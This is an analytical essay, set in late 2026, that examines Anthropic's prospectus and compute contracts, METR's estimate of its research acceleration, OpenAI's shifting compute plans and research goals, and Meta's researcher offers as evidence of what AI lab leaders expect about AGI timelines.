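By November 10, Anthropic had purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for compute. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion. It covers what Anthropic expects to incur before December 31, 2030, with no later starting date, and the year to September 2027 lies within that period. The commitments then divide as follows, in billions of dollars:

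| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

Any list of signed contracts includes less spending for later years, because the company has not yet signed most of the contracts for those years. The drop after 2030 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects to need less compute in the 2030s, or that it expects AGI by 2031.

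Anthropic wouldn't need AGI to pay for an average of $117 billion of compute a year. In the third quarter it earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, $117 billion of compute would correspond to about $200 billion of revenue, two and a half times October's run rate of $81 billion. Revenue would reach that level by the middle of the period, in spring 2029, if it grew a little over 40% a year. That is fast for such a large company but far slower than Anthropic has grown so far.

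Amodei's forecast of trillions in AI revenue before 2030 would require much more compute than Anthropic has contracted for. In his simplified model, a lab that earned $1 trillion of that revenue would need about $667 billion of compute a year, and Anthropic's contracts would cover less than a fifth of that. This gap is weaker evidence of doubt about the forecast than it seems, because data center lead times allow Anthropic to wait until 2027 or 2028 to order much of the compute it wants for 2029.

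Anthropic can also delay part of the decision through an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips in data centers dedicated to its own use (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). It secures the data center space early but defers its commitments to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Long leases on buildings may also be why some payments run to 2045.

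A company would have less reason to wait if it were sure when AGI would arrive and when customers would pay for it. Anthropic may just want to see which chips are best by then. But the arrangement is also good insurance for a company that expects to need enormous amounts of compute but doesn't know in which year.

### What Anthropic must pay and what it can cancel

The clearest figures on cancellation come from the November 2 amendment, when the total was $895.4 billion. They divide it roughly like this:

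| Type of commitment | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending at Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 276.2 | 31% |
| Conditional or terminable | 213.8 | 24% |
| Everything else | 405.4 | 45% |

The last row comes from subtraction and assumes that the other two don't overlap, which they might.

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts these at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can cancel the Microsoft contract for a breach, or drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. The Google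 and Microsoft contracts run until 2033, and the Amazon contract runs until 2036.

The $213.8 billion is less firm, but Anthropic can't cancel all of it at will. It includes contracts that carry a right to terminate and contracts that depend on a supplier finding money, a site or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. If demand for AI collapsed, lenders would probably stop funding such suppliers, and some of Anthropic's obligations would end when it most wanted to be rid of them. But if lenders stopped funding them while demand was still strong, Anthropic would lose compute it needed.

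Very little of this flexibility applies to the coming year. Of the $69.8 billion then due by September 2027, only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable. The commitments may also grow. Sean notes that the total excludes additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, estimated to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

To see whether $900.9 billion breaks Amodei's rule of being able to pay even in a 10th-percentile scenario, suppose that revenue stopped growing and stayed at $81 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute, stock-based pay and donation charges ran at about $18 billion a year. If those stayed the same and the company bought no compute beyond its existing contracts, its annual cash flow would be, in billions of dollars:

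To September 2027: 81 − 70.7 − 18 = about −8

From then to the end of 2030: 81 − 117 − 18 = −54

Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash and credit would last until about spring 2030. Selling shares at the bottom of the price range would keep the company funded past the end of 2030, even if every contract were binding. The commitments therefore fit Amodei's rule if a bad scenario means several years without growth.

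Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills stay fixed. In a worse scenario, where revenue fell by a third and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money in late 2029 even with the share sale. But Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

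Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose about eightfold between January and October 2026, and it had plenty of cash, so the same rule allowed a much larger commitment. The size of the contracts therefore doesn't show that Amodei has become more confident about AGI since December 2025.

### Employee costs

Anthropic's employees cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $107,000 per person per month. That implies an average of about 5,300 employees, each costing nearly $1.3 million a year. The per-person cost is an average across everyone from research scientists to office staff, so it doesn't show what Anthropic pays the few researchers its rivals most want to hire.

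The $1.7 billion almost certainly includes shares as well as cash. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations. On $17 billion of revenue, that is a profit of about $2.5 billion. If only the donation charges were excluded, Anthropic would have made $1.4 billion. The difference of about $1.1 billion should be stock-based pay.

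If the $1.7 billion includes those shares, cash pay and benefits come to about $0.6 billion, or $450,000 a year per employee. If it doesn't, they come to almost $1.3 million a year per employee, which is hard to believe.

The recorded cost can also be much lower than the shares' current value. Companies normally value a share grant on the day they make it and record that value as a cost over the vesting period. Someone who joined Anthropic when it was worth a small fraction of its present value may hold shares worth many times their recorded cost.

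At the third quarter's rate, a year of employee costs would total $6.8 billion, or 9.6% of the $70.7 billion due over the next year under the compute and other contracts. But this compares the cost of the current workforce with next year's contract payments. In the third quarter, employees cost 17% as much as compute. If Anthropic's staff costs grow as fast as its compute costs, that ratio will stay at 17%.

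The ratio helps explain why high pay is weak evidence of belief in AGI. A 50% raise for every employee would cost Anthropic $3.4 billion a year, less than 5% of the coming year's contract payments. The raise would be worth paying for if it made the company's chips even slightly more productive, whether they were training an AGI or answering customers' questions. A low ratio also doesn't show that Anthropic expects AI to replace its staff, because much of the compute serves customers, and that part of the bill would grow with sales even if the models stopped improving.

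### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic's contracts and staff costs would be normal at many fast-growing technology companies, but its account of its research is more unusual. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

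The changes Anthropic made between one version of the prospectus and the next are more informative than a warning about losing to rivals, which any company's lawyers might include. The changes concern its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its own models. The policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. It could build a model that can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of improvement could double, so that its models advance as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An expected doubling is enough, even if Anthropic hasn't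 yet observed it.

In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it acknowledged that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

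A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Zinner points out that the report and the prospectus can both be right, because the report describes a single model and the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

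Anthropic's account implies that it had not built AGI by November 2026, because an AI that matched people at nearly all intellectual work could do its researchers' jobs. Anthropic expected AI to keep speeding up its research, but it didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its statement is therefore about as consistent with a forecast of AGI in 2027 as with one in 2032.

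Anthropic had a legal reason to change the wording. Once it had decided that it met the threshold, leaving "may imminently meet" in the prospectus could have misled the people buying its shares. That is a simpler explanation than a wish to attract investors with news of rapid progress before the shares were priced, which Anthropic expected to happen on November 18.

The decision also creates work for Anthropic. At the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to watch for dangerous behavior by its staff and its models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic chose these measures itself, and their cost is unclear. Still, if it only wanted to impress investors, it could have described its progress without saying that it had crossed a safety threshold.

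### METR's estimate

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has partly checked the claim of faster progress. It sent staff to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

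METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR was 95% confident that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

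METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

There are good reasons to be careful with the estimate. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work such as choosing which research to pursue.

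Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The removed evidence includes forecasts for future models, which are most relevant to a threshold that Anthropic says it met based on expectations.

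Even so, METR's work makes it less likely that Anthropic exaggerated its progress to sell shares, because Anthropic was, if anything, slower than METR to acknowledge how fast it was moving. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

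### Muted warnings or empty ones

Critics disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic's warnings of danger, and Mowshowitz finds them too muted. The filing mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, only briefly and in the passive voice. It treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical faults. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission but otherwise sound as much like a normal company as possible, so it played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety.

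d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, finds the warnings empty. The article contrasts the company's "pious claims" about preventing a catastrophe with a trillion-dollar share offering and a pace of development that bring one closer.

By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played down the dangers of AI in its prospectus, even though companies benefit legally from describing their risks. It seems to have judged that talk of extinction would put off more investors than it attracted. If its talk of danger were mainly marketing, as Kersting has suggested of the industry, a prospectus would be a natural place to use it. The omission therefore counts against that theory, at least for this audience, but it doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic's leaders privately think AI is.

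In one of its stronger warnings, Anthropic wrote that as Claude does more of the company's work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". Those processes might then become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. The warning is defensive and hedged with "may", but few companies have a reason to write one like it. Anthropic's plan to monitor its own AI systems addresses the same problem.

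Anthropic's behavior supports d'Ancona's complaint more strongly than its wording does. On September 12, while METR was working inside the company, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR then found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had about doubled. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens with this contrast. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

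Refusing to slow down while rivals continue doesn't prove that a company's warnings are insincere. The company may fear AGI but expect a less careful rival to build it first, or it may be using its rivals as an excuse.

### Rapid progress with ordinary contracts

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, takes Anthropic's behavior as proof of strong conviction. The essay describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, after which it would pause and use up its lead on research into making AI safe. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

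Parts of the prospectus fit that account, especially the plan to use AI to build better AI, but the contracts can be explained without it. Anthropic could pay for them by growing a little over 40% a year, and it is delaying its chip orders until it knows more. A well-run company with no view on AGI could have signed the same leases if it expected AI to become a huge business.

Such a company would have had much less reason to tell investors that AI was about to double the pace of its research. That statement carries legal risk, and METR's estimate broadly supports it. The filings are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect AI itself to improve quickly. They are much weaker evidence that the leaders expect a country of geniuses by 2028, because AI could double the pace of work on well-specified tasks and still be years away from matching people at everything else.

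The documents fit what Amodei told Patel in February, when he said he was confident about the technology but unsure when customers would pay for it. The next round of contracts will be a better test of whether Anthropic's leaders still expect AI revenue to reach the trillions before 2030. If they do, $117 billion a year will not buy nearly enough compute for a leading share of that revenue, and they will have to sign contracts for several times as much by about 2028.

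## OpenAI's changing compute plans and its dated research goals

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 goal instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company was also planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on compute, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

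Since then, the first date has passed and OpenAI has not changed the second, but it has changed its compute plan twice. The timing of those changes gives some evidence about whether its spending depends on its research forecast.

### The first deadline

The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, and the 2028 system as one that could run research projects on its own. Altman said at the time that OpenAI might completely fail to reach these goals. A company can set a goal it has less than an even chance of meeting, so March 2028 isn't necessarily anyone's median forecast.

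On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

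But the same post reports that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Human interns need help too, so the intern label is fair, but OpenAI set and defined the goal and judged whether it had met it.

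OpenAI also reported "strong progress" toward the March 2028 goal. It now describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision, which sounds a little weaker than the fully autonomous system in the October roadmap. It added that it doesn't yet know how to safely let AI improve itself without limit, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough.

Altman's personal forecasts are bolder and less steady. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if no model could do things beyond human ability by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). TechYes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* reports that early in 2026 he told Forbes "we basically have built AGI", then said a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement". By August he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath, 2026,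 *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*). In December he said he could not confidently predict what the world would look like in three years, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新预言摊牌* (2026), a Chinese account of the podcast in which he spoke of the singularity.

The August forecast and the March 2028 goal are hard to reconcile. An AGI could do AI research, so OpenAI would have its automated researcher as soon as it had AGI. Either Altman expected to beat the company's goal by more than a year, or he uses "AGI" to mean something weaker than an automated researcher. His earlier retraction makes the second explanation more likely, so the company's goal is the better forecast to compare with its spending.

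### Three compute plans on one timeline

Comparing OpenAI's headline compute figures is misleading because they cover different years. By late 2025, OpenAI had announced deals totaling about $1.4 trillion over about eight years. HSBC analysts estimated that $792 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure would come due between late 2025 and 2030, and the full $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Fortune, 2025).

In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. In a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, it forecast $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

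OpenAI's forecast for its 2030 revenue rose over the same months. In late 2025 it expected about $200 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. The July presentation put the figure at $350 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

The February revenue forecast of more than $280 billion must be for 2030 alone. Think Intelligence's *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint* describes it as cumulative, but a company that took in $280 billion and spent $600 billion on compute would lose at least $320 billion, and the newsletter puts the losses at just over $100 billion.

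| Date of plan | Headline compute figure | Period | Compute through 2030 | Revenue forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | About eight years, to 2033 | $792 billion (HSBC estimate) | $200 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | $600 billion | Over $280 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $856 billion | $350 billion |

In February, OpenAI cut its spending plan from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but about three quarters of that drop came from leaving out the years after 2030. For the years that both plans cover, OpenAI cut its planned spending by about 24%. By July it was planning to spend 8% more than under the original deals.

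These percentages are rough because HSBC's timeline is an outside estimate and, as Stan warns, "compute" in February and "compute and infrastructure" in July may not cover the same things. The Decoder describes internal projections, also from February, in which OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. If that is the right comparison, planned spending rose by 29% between February and July rather than 43%.

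### What OpenAI has signed

By November 2026 OpenAI had signed about $730 billion of compute contracts, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which adds up deals from company announcements and suppliers' filings. It counts contracts at face value and uses the maximum for deals worth "up to" some amount.

| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Can OpenAI cancel? |
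|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | 250 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | about 138 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | 42 | Partly |

The Amazon figure is the two labs' combined $248 billion in signed Amazon commitments minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. No public document gives the cancellation terms for 94% of the total. Anthropic disclosed its terms because it was selling shares to the public, and OpenAI hasn't had to disclose its own.

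Some of the contracts in the $730 billion run past 2030, so that figure is also not a share of the $856 billion. Oracle's contract is due to start in 2027 and last about five years. The tracker leaves out data center leases, such as the one Deutscher (2026) describes in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Filling that campus with chips would cost $100–150 billion a year at Amodei's price per gigawatt, so the lease mostly gives OpenAI room to buy more later. OpenAI was still signing contracts in mid-November, when it took 457 megawatts from the cloud company TensorWave for six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

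OpenAI can't pay for all this from its own income, so other companies have borrowed on its behalf. By November 2025 its partners had about $100 billion of debt tied to it (The Irish Times, *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, 2025). Oracle alone had sold $18 billion of bonds. A year later Oracle was still reassuring investors, insisting that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026).

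If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI would go bankrupt owing far more than it has, and Oracle and its lenders would bear much of the loss. This makes OpenAI's contracts weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. Leaders who fear bankruptcy less than Amodei does can sign almost anything their suppliers will accept, so the size of their contracts depends more on the suppliers' confidence than on their own forecast.

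Altman gives a different reason for buying so much compute. In November 2025 he said the risk of having too little was "more significant and more likely" than that of having too much, Fortune reported. In terms of the newsvendor rule, he thinks a shortage costs more than a surplus, so he buys enough to meet a high percentile of demand.

By December 2026 he was also arguing, according to 凤凰网, that people underestimate future demand because they overlook how fast the compute one problem can use is growing. He described groups of 10,000 AI agents that divide up a single hard problem, with some looking for a proof and others for counterexamples. If he is right, Amodei's point about diminishing returns is weaker than it seemed, at least for research. His argument about demand would justify buying a lot of compute even if AGI were ten years away.

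### Why the plans changed

OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for its research goal throughout, so a change in the goal can't explain why it cut its compute plan in February or raised it by July. Its leaders may have privately changed their minds about the odds of meeting the goal, but nothing they said suggests that they became less confident in the winter and more confident by the summer.

Expected revenue is a better explanation. In late 2025 OpenAI planned to spend about four times its forecast 2030 revenue on compute through 2030. After the February reset the ratio was between 2.1 and 2.4, depending on which February figure is right, and in July it was 2.4. Think Intelligence described the February plan as tying spending more directly to expected revenue.

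Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that the company's revenue rises with its compute, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. Annualized revenue grew from about $2 billion to just over $20 billion over the same period, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. HSBC's analysts said OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade. At the same ratio, that would bring in about $360 billion a year, very close to the July forecast. OpenAI could have arrived at its plan by extending the trend of the previous three years, without assuming that it would build AGI.

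Revenue doesn't explain why the plan grew so large. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI expected to spend just over $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. Two months later, its announced deals implied about five times as much. The two figures may count different costs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Altman was already this optimistic before those two months. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would probably bring systems with novel insights. The new development in the autumn was that Oracle, Microsoft and others agreed to build on credit. HSBC's analysts then calculated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030, and investors' worry about that kind of gap is the most likely reason for the February cut.

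OpenAI's finances are still tight. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects its cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, to be about $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than the $25 billion in the February projections. But the forecast for 2027 has dropped from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the two-year total has risen only slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI seems to be mostly spending the money sooner rather than spending more.

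OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on course to spend it all by 2028, according to Milwaukee Sun. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. It will probably need much more at about the time the automated researcher is due. A research breakthrough would make that money easier to raise, so OpenAI has reason both to try hard to meet the date and to be generous in judging whether it has.

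According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI would not raise cash by selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He told the magazine that safety, rather than business pressure, had to set the company's pace. Forgoing the sale could be a real sacrifice, but it was also a poor year for one because growth had slowed in the first half, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted.

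OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a research delay wouldn't lead it to buy much less compute. After early signs that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly used the idle chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If a lab always has another use for its chips, it can order them without being sure what it will have built by 2028.

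### Shares that vest after March 2028

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across roughly 4,000 people. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46% of the $13.07 billion in 2025 revenue reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based pay ran at an annual rate of roughly $0.8 million per employee.

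A typical OpenAI grant vests over four years. New employees once had to stay for a year before any of their shares vested. OpenAI cut that waiting period to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December. In August 2025 it gave some researchers and engineers special bonuses, paid quarterly over two years.

If a researcher received a four-year grant in October 2025, 60% of the shares will have vested by March 2028, after 29 of the 48 months. If OpenAI meets its goal, an AI will be able to do the researcher's job while the other 40% vests. It seems odd to promise someone shares for work that OpenAI aims to have an AI doing by then.

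The promise costs OpenAI less than it seems to, though, because employees who leave normally lose their unvested shares. If OpenAI no longer needed the researcher in 2028, it could end the job and keep the remaining 40%. A four-year grant therefore makes sense for an employer whether or not it expects automation. The employee takes more of the risk, so a researcher who believed in the March 2028 date would have reason to ask for faster vesting, or for a promise that their shares will vest in full if OpenAI lets them go.

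OpenAI's removal of the waiting period is a small step in that direction, since new staff now own some equity almost at once. But competition for researchers explains the change just as well. A candidate with several offers will prefer one that doesn't leave them without equity if the job ends after five months.

The researcher may also see the grant mainly as a stake in the company. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so shares granted at the first price have gained about 150%, before allowing for shares issued since. If the company automates research, the last 40% of the grant to vest could be worth more than the rest was at the start. In that case the grant pays for work done before 2028, and the later vesting dates are meant to keep people from leaving early.

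A forecast of total pay is better evidence of whether OpenAI expects to replace its staff. According to the Journal, OpenAI told investors in 2025 that it expected stock-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would raise it from $6 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2030. A company that expected to need far fewer people after March 2028 would have less reason to budget for this. OpenAI may be planning to keep plenty of people to supervise automated researchers, or it may have extended a trend without considering how its research goal would affect its payroll.

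### Advertisements and modest revenue forecasts

Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Critics such as Newport, who had made the same complaint about the Sora video app, thought OpenAI was acting like a company that expected to be selling attention for years. Hassabis was surprised that OpenAI had turned to ads so early and guessed that it needed the revenue.

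OpenAI's usual answer is that income from products pays for compute. The leaked accounts for 2025 allow a rough check. OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on direct operating costs, $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $19.2 billion on research and development, according to Digitec's *Leaked figures show*. Taking the first two from revenue gives, in billions of dollars:

13.07 − 7.5 − 5.7 = about −0.1

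OpenAI's product sales roughly broke even, so investors paid for essentially all of its research. Ads are a sensible way to change this, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing but still cost money to serve. The answer therefore describes what OpenAI hopes its products will do more accurately than what they had done by 2025. Products did help indirectly, because a popular chatbot makes it much easier to raise $122 billion.

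The accounts also bear on the more serious worry that consumer products take chips away from research. Of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, $10.6 billion went to training new models and $6 billion to answering users' prompts. Research still got most of the compute in the year OpenAI launched Sora. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora as it concentrated on coding and business tools. Six months later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage.

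Ads are therefore no better evidence of a long timeline than Sora was. The revenue forecasts are more awkward for OpenAI. Going from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 requires growth of about 77% a year:

$36 billion × 1.77 × 1.77 × 1.77 × 1.77 = about $350 billion

According to Deutscher, OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of the third quarter of 2026 was 77% higher than a year earlier. The forecast therefore assumes that OpenAI will keep growing at its current rate on average. That is very optimistic for an ordinary company, since growth usually slows with size, but it is well below what people expect from AGI. Amodei expects the industry's revenue to reach the trillions before 2030.

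In the plan OpenAI showed a supplier, its revenue growth slows as 2030 approaches. If revenue grew by exactly 77% every year, the five-year total would be about $760 billion, but OpenAI forecasts $840 billion. To reach that higher total with the same first and last years, revenue must grow faster early on and slower later. If OpenAI expected an automated researcher in March 2028 to transform its products, one might expect the plan to show growth speeding up after that date.

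There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The presentation was for a computing deal, and a supplier wants to know whether OpenAI can pay its bills even if nothing extraordinary happens. OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and if it promised investors AGI revenue in 2029 and didn't deliver, it would find it hard to raise money again. Altman has also admitted that the economy is adopting AI more slowly than he expected, so he could believe OpenAI will meet its 2028 goal and still expect most of the revenue after 2030.

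But companies raising money are also tempted to forecast high, and OpenAI raised its forecast for 2030 by 75% between late 2025 and July 2026. If $350 billion is a cautious number, it doesn't show what OpenAI's leaders expect, so it isn't evidence for a long or a short timeline. If it is their best guess, they expect the automated researcher either to arrive late or to earn very little in its first two years.

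### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

Under deals from 2023, OpenAI was tied to Microsoft until it officially declared that it had achieved AGI, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. By that standard, OpenAI's own projections put AGI some way off, since in February 2026 the company expected its first year of positive cash flow to be 2030, at $39 billion.

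OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a more conventional business. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI by itself, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. An early declaration was still worth a lot of money to OpenAI, which would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel had verified AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

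In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining terms that depended on AGI. OpenAI now pays the revenue share through 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. So when Altman forecast in August that OpenAI would soon have a system he would call AGI, such a claim could no longer release the company from its payments to Microsoft. That removed one reason to doubt his sincerity, though he still had investors to impress.

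OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud as part of the October 2025 settlement, in which Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right to be OpenAI's first choice for compute. That commitment makes up about a third of the value of all the contracts OpenAI has signed. Because OpenAI made it partly to secure Microsoft's agreement, it may be weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI's leaders thought they would need by 2028.

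## Meta's researcher offers and data-center spending

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising and made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025. Unlike OpenAI, it could therefore start a huge AI program without first persuading lenders. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Reece (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised to build an "elite and talent-dense team" and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute to create superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people. "We have the capital from our business to do this," he wrote.

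The pay offers that followed are hard to interpret without considering Meta's data-center spending, because a researcher's value to Meta depends on how much compute they direct. Many people nonetheless took the offers as proof that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence soon.

### A reported maximum and actual pay

The best-documented offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023 and later co-founding the startup Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion, but only if he received the highest possible bonuses and Meta's shares performed extremely well. Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay. In September 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving.

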